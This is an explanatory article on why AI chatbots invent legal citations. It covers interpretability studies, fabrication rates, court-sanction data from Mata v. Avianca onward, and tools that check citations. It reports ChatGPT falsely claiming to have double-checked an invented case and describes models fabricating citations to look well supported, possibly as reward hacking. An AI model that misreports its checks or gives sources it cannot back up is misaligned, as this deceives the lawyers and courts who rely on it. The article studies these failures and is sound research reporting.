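The paper gives a counterexample to some critics' view that hallucination is inevitable and changes in scoring are irrelevant. It describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would be too limited for most chatbot users. OpenAI's own page on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

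Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. A real precedent cited with one wrong digit in its page number counts as wrong, just as an invented ruling does. A hedged answer such as "I think there was a case in the late 1980s, but check this" doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

The scoring argument also depends on the model having some internal signal of how likely it is to be right. Without that signal, a penalty for wrong answers could make the model abstain more often, but not specifically on the questions it would get wrong.

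### Familiar names and missing facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for part of the model out of 30 million features. A feature is a unit of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or a US state. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then turned those features up or down in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

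One test used Michael Batkin, a name that sounds made up. Claude continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked it in a conversation which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Well-known names weaken them. For example, when the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

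Changing the features changed the model's answers, as this account predicts. With the "known answer" features turned up, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. With them turned down, it sometimes answered the question about Jordan with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the relevant fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, which held back the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer about Karpathy too.

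A request for a precedent could trigger the same failure, although Lindsey and colleagues did not test one. Suppose a user asks for a ruling by Justice Bertha Wilson on a landlord's duty to repair. If the judge, her court and the subject are all familiar to the model, that familiarity might suppress the "can't answer" features even if the weights hold no such ruling. The model would then produce the most plausible case it could. If so, a question about a famous court may be more likely to produce a made-up case than one about a court that rarely appears in the training data.

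The study's method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers. Turning up the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

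However, earlier work supports the same conclusion. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. They could adjust these directions to make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent attributes for ones it didn't. They found the directions in a model that had only been pretrained, but the same adjustments also worked on the chat version. This suggests that post-training uses a familiarity signal that pretraining has already produced.

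A model's familiarity signal can indicate that a topic is known even when the stored fact is false. In an informal follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small Google model confidently answered "Dubai" when asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower. Adjusting the model's familiarity features still affected that wrong answer.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models from five families. Before each response began, they compared the model's scores for the most likely token that would start an answer and the most likely token that would start an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to answer or abstain in line with the higher score.

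The difference between the scores also helped indicate whether a question had an answer. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the larger margin in favour of answering about 81% of the time, averaged over the models and three sets of questions. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

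Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that drive this choice. They gave every part an adjustable control over how much it contributed, pushed each control up or down, and noted which ones resisted. A median of 5% of the parts mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. Amplifying the abstaining parts, even a thousandfold, barely reduced the number of unsupported answers.

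This differs from the finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which abstains by default unless it recognizes the subject. The two studies used different models, methods and kinds of question, so both may be right. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' questions had no definitive answer and others were missing their supporting document, so they differ somewhat from a question about an obscure judgment. Models also differ in how readily they abstain. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), some models often answered "unknown" when asked about little-known names, while others always wrote a confident biography.

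### The parts of a citation

Once a model has started to answer, it can easily invent a legal citation, because each part follows a rule or comes from a large set of similar possibilities. For example, the North Carolina decision on Judy Norman is cited in American legal writing as *State v. Norman*, 324 N.C. 253 (1989).

| Part | Meaning | How a model could fill it without having the case |
|---|---|---|
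| State v. | A state is prosecuting someone | Standard opening for a criminal case |
| Norman | The defendant's surname | Any common surname |
| 324 | The volume of the law reports | A number that suits the year |
| N.C. | *North Carolina Reports* | Follows from the court |
| 253 | The page on which the decision begins | Almost any number up to several hundred |
| 1989 | The year of the decision | Any year that suits the story |

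A model can learn the pattern of a citation from thousands of examples and apply it to a case that doesn't exist. The surname and page number are hard to get right because nothing else in the citation determines them. Like a birthday, each has one right value and hundreds of wrong ones that look just as plausible.

A reader can't spot a wrong page number by looking at it. The number may even lead to a real decision. If a volume holds 100 decisions in 800 pages, a case starts on one page in eight, though almost certainly an unrelated one. Someone who checks only that the volume and page exist could therefore miss that the precedent is made up.

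### What happens when a user asks for citations

Asking a chatbot for sources may make fabricated citations more likely. Naboulsi (2026) tested this on open models in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. An answer with citations looks well supported, so a grader who never checks them would reward real and false ones alike.

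The study used 900 questions, divided equally between US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known works, and a third were about real but rarely cited ones. The rarely cited legal works were district court opinions with 2 to 49 later citations. The remaining questions asked about things that do not exist, so any citation given as an answer had to be false.

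Twelve versions of open models answered every question. They came from three series, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2, and each series included the base model, which had only been pretrained, and three successive stages of post-training. Each question came in four forms:

- a plain version;
- a version that asked for at least two citations;
- a version that said admitting uncertainty was better than guessing;
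- a version that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.

This gave 43,200 answers and 40,840 citations. An answer counted as containing a fabrication if at least one of its citations was false, and an answer without citations counted as free of fabrication.

| Models | Answers with a fabrication, plain question | Answers with a fabrication, citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
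| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The following figures are estimates from a statistical model. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 39.5 percentage points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. For the legal questions alone, the difference was 42.5 points. Post-trained models fabricated about 28 points more often when asked for citations than when asked only for a long answer, so length does not explain the result.

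Base models often cited nothing when asked for citations, so their low rates don't show that they are more reliable. The OLMo base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. Naboulsi then added three more models, including the Qwen2.5-72B base model, which fabricated in 72% of its answers when asked for citations, up from 48%. With these models included, the difference between base and post-trained models shrank to 41.5 points, while the rise within post-trained models stayed almost the same.

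Part of that rise occurs because a model asked for sources gives more citations, and a single false one is enough for the whole answer to count as a fabrication. Controlling for the number of citations made the effect much smaller in the larger group of models, but did not remove it.

The study's other main prediction failed. Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate because training rewards it, post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about real but rarely cited works. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. But it rose about as steeply for well-known works, and the estimate from fifteen models was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of the first stage, in which models learn to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences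 or rewards.

The way the study identified false citations adds uncertainty. A program first looked up each citation in databases, including CourtListener for American cases. A language model with web search then judged those that the program had marked as fabricated or could not verify. Naboulsi later found that the program had also accepted too many citations as real. In a hand check, only 12 of 20 accepted citations were right. The figures above include a new review of 6,852 citations at risk of this error. Without that review, the 47.8-point difference falls to 33.5 points.

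The judging model made mistakes too. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, the whole procedure caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated really were. Partway through the work, the share of citations the judge called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, and Naboulsi could not establish why. Most tests showed no sign that this shift affected some kinds of prompt more than others, but they could have missed a small effect. Naboulsi alone labelled the hand-checked citations. The direction and size of the differences are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

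Legal citations were especially hard to judge because the judging model had no access to CourtListener. A web search could confirm that a case name existed without showing that the cited volume and page belonged to it. The study may therefore have undercounted citations that paired a real case name with a false volume or page number.

In the smallest Llama series, Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier on the final model's internal activity as it wrote citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The model's activity differs between real and fabricated citations, but this does not show that the model represents fabricated citations as false or could use the difference to avoid writing them.

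Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". A simple program that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, rated a post-trained model's answers above its base model's in 86% of comparisons. When both answers had the same number of citations, this advantage almost disappeared. A grader that counts sources without checking them would therefore give higher scores to models that fabricate more. But post-trained models may simply follow instructions better, and a model that complies with a request for sources it cannot supply will invent some even if its training never rewarded fabrication. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different graders, some that check whether each citation exists and some that do not.

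## How many made-up precedents turn up in tests and in courts?

Naboulsi could report percentages because the experiment saved every citation the models wrote, real or false. In court, a judge who discovers a made-up precedent may write about it, but nobody counts the AI-assisted filings in which every citation was sound, or those in which a false one went unnoticed. Court records can therefore be used to count discovered errors, but not to calculate an error rate.

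### Error rates in tests

In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research products made for lawyers, and published the results a year later as *Hallucination-Free?* The products used retrieval, and some companies had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that tools such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered wrongly 17% to 33% of the time. An answer can be wrong because it misstates a real ruling, so the share of answers with an invented case may have been much lower. The figures also describe products that are now two years old.

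In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point. They gave all eight the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in two legal databases. They called a citation hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

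About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models failed this check. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase (*p* = 0.001). The series ends with GPT-5.1, so it doesn't cover models from 2026.

The researchers wrote their requests by working backwards from court filings that already contained AI errors. The requests therefore probably favour matters that chatbots get wrong, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary legal drafting. The comparison between models is sounder because they all answered the same requests.

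The test gives little support to the idea that a newer model might do worse simply because it cites more obscure cases, which are harder for models to learn. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate, even though the median case it cited had as few as 105 later citations. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited were landmarks with more than 500.

Newer models also put more citations into each document, so a reader may see more false ones even when the rate per citation is low. The table shows the chance that a document contains at least one false citation, assuming for simplicity that errors are independent.

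| Rate per citation | Document with 10 citations | Document with 20 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 12% | 22% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 49% | 74% |

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for something they do not say, which was by far the most common fault in the Colombian test. Manrique and colleagues assembled 1,042 questions on Colombian law, and experts edited most of them before approving them. Fifteen models answered without looking anything up and were told to cite the legal source for each answer. In the answers to 350 of the questions, GPT-5.4 then checked all 5,140 citations that included a number. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real legal rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a rule that did not exist.

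Part of the reason may be what the models had to cite. Colombia has a civil-law system, and the test counted citations to "norms", such as an article of a statute. Articles in a code are numbered in sequence, so a model that guesses a number between 889 and 1324 in the Colombian Commercial Code will nearly always hit a real article, though on another subject. A guessed citation to an American case is much less likely to match a real one. The 1.6% is therefore not a measure of how often models invent precedents.

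Misdirected citations are also harder to catch than invented cases. A search soon raises suspicion about an invented case, but it finds the source named in a misdirected citation, so the reader has to open that source and compare it with the claim.

Citation accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while Nvidia's Nemotron 49B got only 23.1%. Invented rules were concentrated in weak models, at 5.8% for Amazon's Nova Lite and 4.9% for Nemotron. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the best performer, but it did not appear to favour its own answers. A legal expert and two students scored a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. On overall quality, GPT-5.4 rated its own answers 0.70 points lower than they did on a five-point scale, and other models' answers 0.48 points lower.

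The same team agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In all the other cases, the team found one that the judge had missed. If the sample is typical, the true share of bad citations is somewhat higher than the published one.

Seven of the ten questions with the lowest-scoring written answers asked for one exact fact. Three asked for the name of the judge who wrote a particular ruling, and four for the number of an article in a 2022 law on conciliation. Such facts are as arbitrary as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' account. The models did much better at explaining the difference between two legal concepts.

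Consulting a second chatbot would have been a weak safeguard. On the multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen models got 84.3% right, less than the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone. How well an answer addressed the question also had almost no correlation with whether it was correct.

### The count of court decisions

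Most counts of court cases rely on a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris. It covers decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The material is typically a made-up case, but it may be a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling. Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss the matter more than in passing, and he notes that the full number of fake citations in court filings is necessarily larger.

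According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to American legal data, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Earlier totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and from two older versions of Charlotin's page. The last column shows each increase divided by the number of days, which is approximate for the older versions of the page.

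| Date | Cases worldwide | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 | 7 |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 | 4.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 4.9 |

The steepest growth came around the turn of the year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. Since January the total has kept rising quickly, but the daily pace has not increased. He also adds older decisions that he learned of late, so the pace is only a rough guide to how many decisions courts were issuing at the time.

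Langham (2026) sorted the American entries by year for the Maryland State Bar Association in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. She found 11 for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to 27 July.

By Vaquill's count, people who represent themselves account for 885 American entries, or 59%, while 587 involve a lawyer. The share was also about 60% at the start of June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) analyzed 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. Neither figure shows who is more careless, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes.

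Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the database's 587 lawyer entries. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57 of those, and a product sold to lawyers appears in roughly 30 to 40. ChatGPT may appear more often simply because more people use it.

Law360 Canada reported at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, or nearly two per decision. The decisions came from 42 courts and tribunals, and only seven decisions dated from 2024. The 211 isn't comparable with Charlotin's 2,184, which counts decisions, some of them involving several invented cases.

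### What courts did about it

Many entries in the database record no punishment, only a warning or an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why the court should not penalise them.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 524 | 668 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral to a disciplinary body | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of entries with a fine fell by half and the share with a referral fell further, so Langham's numbers don't support her conclusion that judges have run out of patience. They don't prove that judges have become lenient either, because some of the 2026 entries are orders to show cause, and a penalty may still follow. Most fines are modest, and the most common range in both years was $1,000 to $5,000, though six fines exceeded $50,000.

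The largest sum Vaquill found in a case involving an American lawyer is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, before a federal court in Oregon. Such sums can include the other side's legal fees. Someone had deleted the fake cases from the filing but left in the statements of law that went with them. In December 2025, the court called this a cover-up, not a correction. Deleting an invented precedent can thus leave the rule it supposedly established in the argument without support.

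How lawyers respond once someone finds the error can matter as much as the error itself. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, on 3 June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that a lighter penalty might have been warranted if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they moved to correct the filing. The Fifth Circuit had made a similar point in February in *Fletcher v. Experian*, when it imposed a $2,500 penalty. The penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first made the problem famous, was $5,000.

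Courts also punish the misuse of real cases. Charlotin's entry for *Miller v. Regions Bank*, a federal case in Alabama from May 2026, lists four false quotations from case law but no invented cases. The lawyer had obtained the quotations from ChatGPT. The court removed the lawyer from the case, imposed a six-month ban from the court and made a referral to the bar. On the same day, a federal court in California declined to sanction a lawyer over three items of fabricated case law.

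Judges appear in the database too. Langham counts eight American entries for which a judge was responsible, four from 2025 and four from the first seven months of 2026. One is probably *H. C. v. Contreras*, which a California appeal court decided on 28 May 2026. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI in that case, with one item of fabricated case law and one misrepresented legal rule, and gives the outcome as "Judgment reversed and remanded". It is unclear from his entry whether the judge's own order relied on the invented case, or whether the appeal court reversed the judgment for that reason. For *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, Charlotin names only a judge as the user of AI and lists four items of fabricated case law.

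### Why the counts do not give a rate

Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) calls the 719 cases then in the database "a drop in the ocean" of American litigation. That is true, but dividing by all litigation doesn't produce an error rate for chatbots, since many filings involve no AI at all. The number of decisions that enter the database in a year is roughly a product of five quantities:

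*C* = *F* × *u* × *e* × *d* × *w*

Here *F* is the number of filings, *u* is the share drafted with AI, and *e* is the share of those that reach the court with false material still in them. *d* is the chance that anyone notices, and *w* is the chance that the court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Only *e* measures errors, and it also depends on how carefully people check a chatbot's work.

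American entries rose fourteenfold between 2024 and 2025. If AI use, detection and reporting had each grown by a factor of 2.4, that would explain the whole increase with no change in *e*. The true factors are unknown, but all three have probably risen. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Charlotin credits other people with finding many of his entries. He has also built a program that checks references. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court issued a warning without determining whether the brief contained hallucinated material, but Charlotin reports that his program found at least two instances.

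eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, and asks why, in that case, people have not found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. The objection overlooks how the database works. It lists court decisions, so a fake citation that nobody noticed in 2023 left no decision for anyone to find later.

The number of false citations can rise even as a model's error rate falls, if more people use it. In Liu and colleagues' test, the error rate for ChatGPT's default model fell about twentyfold between the GPT-3.5 models and mid-2024, while American entries more than tripled from 2023 to 2024.

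Some errors are also easier to detect than others. Most of the May 2026 entries in Charlotin's database involve fabricated material, and fewer involve only a real case that someone misquoted or misdescribed. In the Colombian test, the proportions were reversed. This is partly because the models were citing different material, but the database may also miss most misdescribed cases because they are harder to catch.

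## Can a chatbot tell whether a cited case exists?

A lawyer who doubts a citation may ask the chatbot that supplied it whether the case exists. A New York lawyer did this in *Mata v. Avianca*, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed a decision it had made up. Researchers have since tested chatbots and purpose-built checkers on mixtures of real and false citations. Checkers that can search do better, but they may report a real source as false when the records they search are incomplete.

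### The lawyer who asked ChatGPT

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York, according to the court's *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit for such claims.

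Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had no experience with this question. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports the judge's finding that he turned to ChatGPT after Fastcase, a legal database, did not help. ChatGPT gave him decisions that supported the argument, but six of them did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca (2023) cited them to the court in *Affirmation in Opposition* on 1 March 2023.

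One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) reconstructs the events from court documents. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find *Varghese* or any case resembling it. A passage quoted from *Varghese* relied on *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, described as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision. The Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman* in 1996, and that case did not address the time limit.

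On 11 April, Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of the cited decisions. Counsel Stack's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) reproduces the order, which warned that the court would dismiss the case if he didn't. Two weeks later LoDuca filed what looked like the decisions. Willison recognised five of the attachments as scanned screenshots of ChatGPT because an arrow from its interface was still visible. Avianca's lawyers searched for the docket numbers on the documents and found that they belonged to different cases.

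Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and he attached screenshots of the exchange to a sworn statement on 25 May. One answer contained an apology for earlier confusion, a claim to have double-checked, and the statement that *Varghese* "does indeed exist and can be found on legal research databases". Willison's timeline does not date the exchange, so it is unclear whether Schwartz asked before or after the first filing.

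Schwartz also had evidence that the cases might not exist. The law firm Proskauer reports that he testified he had searched for some of them without finding them, but believed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He had thought it was a search engine, according to live notes of the hearing by Inner City Press (2023).

Besides imposing the $5,000 penalty, the judge ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to every real judge credited with writing a fake decision, according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). He called the legal analysis in the invented *Varghese* decision "gibberish", so a lawyer who read it closely could have become suspicious without checking a database.

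### Why asking again is a weak check

ChatGPT had not double-checked anything. Willison pointed out that it had no way to do so, and that "yes, I double-checked" is a common reply to "are you sure?" The same weights produced both answers. The only new input for the second was the conversation, in which ChatGPT had already presented the case as real.

How much a "yes" is worth depends on how often the chatbot also says "yes" to cases that don't exist. Suppose half the citations a lawyer asks about are real, and the chatbot confirms 95% of the real ones and 80% of the invented ones. A "yes" then raises the probability that a case is real from 50% to only 54%. (These percentages are illustrative.)

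Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that an earlier answer can lead a model into errors it would otherwise avoid. They gave GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime;
- whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college;
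- whether a list of twelve flights contains a route from one city to another.

The senator questions are the closest to a search for a precedent, because the answer depends on whether even one instance exists. The right answer was always "no". In one case GPT-4 answered "yes" and named John P. Hale of New Hampshire as a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked about Hale's college in a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered Bowdoin.

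Zhang and colleagues repeated this second step for each wrong answer. In a new session, GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers call it snowballing when a model commits to a mistake and then makes further mistakes to support it.

Their explanation is that the models usually answered before doing any reasoning. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" in 96% of its answers and GPT-3.5 in 98%. Finding out whether a number is prime takes several steps, but the model had to choose its first word in a single step. The explanation that followed tended to support that answer.

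With "Let's think step by step" added to the question, the models got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions, which supports this account. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim it would reject when asked about it separately. Changing how randomly the models chose tokens made little difference.

The study is a poor guide to how often today's chatbots do this. Both models date from 2023, and many newer ones reason before they answer. Every question within a set also had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would do badly on the whole set. GPT-4 got only 17% right, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5, which probably reflects that tendency more than what the two models knew.

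The result suggests that it is better to check a claim in a new session than in the conversation that produced it. However, a new session helps only if the model can recognise the claim as false. GPT-4 could reject a false factor of 9,677 by doing the division. No such calculation could show that *Varghese* was invented, and whatever made the name seem plausible when the model wrote it may make it seem plausible again. On 27 May 2023, Willison asked GPT-3.5 to summarise *Varghese*. It sometimes wrote a realistic summary and sometimes replied that it could find no information.

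### Rejecting real cases

A chatbot that denied that any case existed would never confirm an invented one, but it would be useless for checking citations. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found a partial version of this problem in *Large Legal Fictions*, an early large test of what models knew about American case law. Their questions about randomly chosen federal cases ranged from whether a case existed to what its central holding (the main legal point it decided) was. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time.

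Some test questions contained a false premise, such as asking why a judge dissented from a decision the judge had supported. Models often accepted the premise and gave an explanation. Llama 2 was better at rejecting false premises, but it also denied that real cases and justices existed, so its good result doesn't show that it could tell true from false. A test using only invented cases would have missed this problem, because every denial would have been correct.

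The 58% figure is now old and comes from models that answered without searching. Dahl and colleagues also had no answer key for the questions about central holdings. They compared two of the model's answers and inferred a hallucination if the two conflicted, since both couldn't be right. This method misses hallucinations when the two answers agree but are both wrong, which is also why asking a chatbot twice is a weak check. When Liu and colleagues reused 300 of these answers in their own test, they checked each one against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found only 42 free of hallucination.

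### Checkers of scholarly references

Newer studies test systems that search for a source before judging it. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) covers scholarly references, where a checker's task is much the same as with court cases. Its test set contained 467 false references and 2,889 valid ones. The table gives the share of each group that a checker flagged as false.

| Checker | False references flagged | Valid references flagged |
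|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted directly | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted directly | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted directly | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without search | 26% | 2% |
| CiteAudit, with Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 5% |
| CiteAnchor, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 2% |

The programs CiteAudit and CiteAnchor look up references in bibliographic databases and on the web, and use a language model to judge what they find. Tong and colleagues took the results for CiteAudit and the first three models from an earlier paper, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

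Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 120 of the 467 false references and wrongly flagged 54 valid ones. As part of CiteAnchor, it caught 378 and again wrongly flagged 54. Luna on its own missed most of the false references, so the absence of a flag gave little assurance that a reference was valid. GPT-5.2 flagged so many references that only about one in five of its flags was right.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when false references are rare. If a share *π* of references is false, and a checker flags a share *r* of the false ones and a share *f* of the valid ones, the share of its flags that are right is

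*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

In the test set, 14% of the references were false, and about 88% of CiteAnchor's flags were right. In a set of documents where 2% of references are false, about 47% of its flags would be right. A flag would then be a good reason to look at the reference, but not enough to accuse someone of inventing it.

A reference counted as false in this test may still point to a real work. Tong and colleagues studied 423 of the false references and traced more than half of them (252) each to a single real source. In 185 of those 252, only the authors' names were wrong.

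### Checkers of legal citations

Liu and colleagues built a test for court cases from 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use, and put errors into half of them. The other 300 are the answers from *Large Legal Fictions*. The errors come in five kinds: a citation that leads to no case, a case name that doesn't match its citation, a wrong page within the right case, an altered quotation, and a misstated ruling.

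They tested models with and without tools for searching the web and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. For four of the systems, the table gives the share of errors found and the share of flags that were right.

| Model | Errors found, no tools | Flags that were right, no tools | Errors found, with tools | Flags that were right, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 37% | 84% | 41% |
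| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 25% | 67% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 46% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | – | – | 63% | 76% |

With tools, every model found more errors, but Gemini and Qwen also raised more false alarms, so a smaller share of their flags was correct. GPT-5 found the most errors, although well over half of its flags were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. The better choice depends on whether someone will check each flag by hand.

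With tools, nearly all the models found more than 80% of the non-existent citations and mismatched names. This result may overstate how well they would do on a brief like LoDuca's, because Liu and colleagues made their non-existent citations by changing the volume, reporter or page to implausible values, whereas the citations chatbots invent usually look normal.

Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch. GPT-5 found 53% of them, compared with 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated rulings. The models often could not check a page number, because free copies of court opinions may lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

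GPT-5 also missed errors because it ran out of steps. It could take 30 for each text, such as running a search or opening a document. Of the errors it missed in the three categories the researchers examined, 37% were in parts of the text it had not reached when the steps ran out. In many texts, it repeated a search that had already failed. The systems did, however, find more than ten citation errors that the lawyers had made in the original briefs.

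Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the full text of the decision so that they didn't have to find it. Each model had to judge whether the decision supported a claim, contradicted it, or did neither. The 3,396 claims came from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote them in the style of the bracketed case summaries that lawyers put after a citation.

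The best models were right up to 97% of the time. Across all the models, false claims were easier to catch when the decision contradicted them than when it didn't mention them. Accuracy fell most on claims that the decision discussed a plausible-sounding precedent that appeared nowhere in the text. To reject such a claim, a model has to establish that the precedent is missing from a long document. Giving a chatbot the text of the right judgment makes checking much easier, but some false claims still get through.

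### When "not found" becomes "does not exist"

Most of these checkers look for a citation in a collection of records. If the citation is missing, either the source doesn't exist or the collection is incomplete. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how much this matters, using four models' answers to 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program checked every statute article the models cited against an index of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited.

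Ovcharov looked up the citations from the same answers in two versions of the index. The first drew on about 33,000 court decisions and the second, ten weeks later, on 58 million. The share of the models' citations that seemed to be invented fell from 15% to 21% with the smaller index to between 0.1% and 1.1% with the larger one. The order of the four models also changed, but the differences between them were too small to rank them.

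Ovcharov used a separate register of statutes to find out which index was right. The small index had flagged 54 citations by a fifth system, LEX Chat, but all 54 were real articles. In reply to one question about customs violations, LEX Chat had cited articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which make up the chapter on that subject. The small index contained none of the six. An earlier version of the paper had treated results from the small index as a measure of hallucination.

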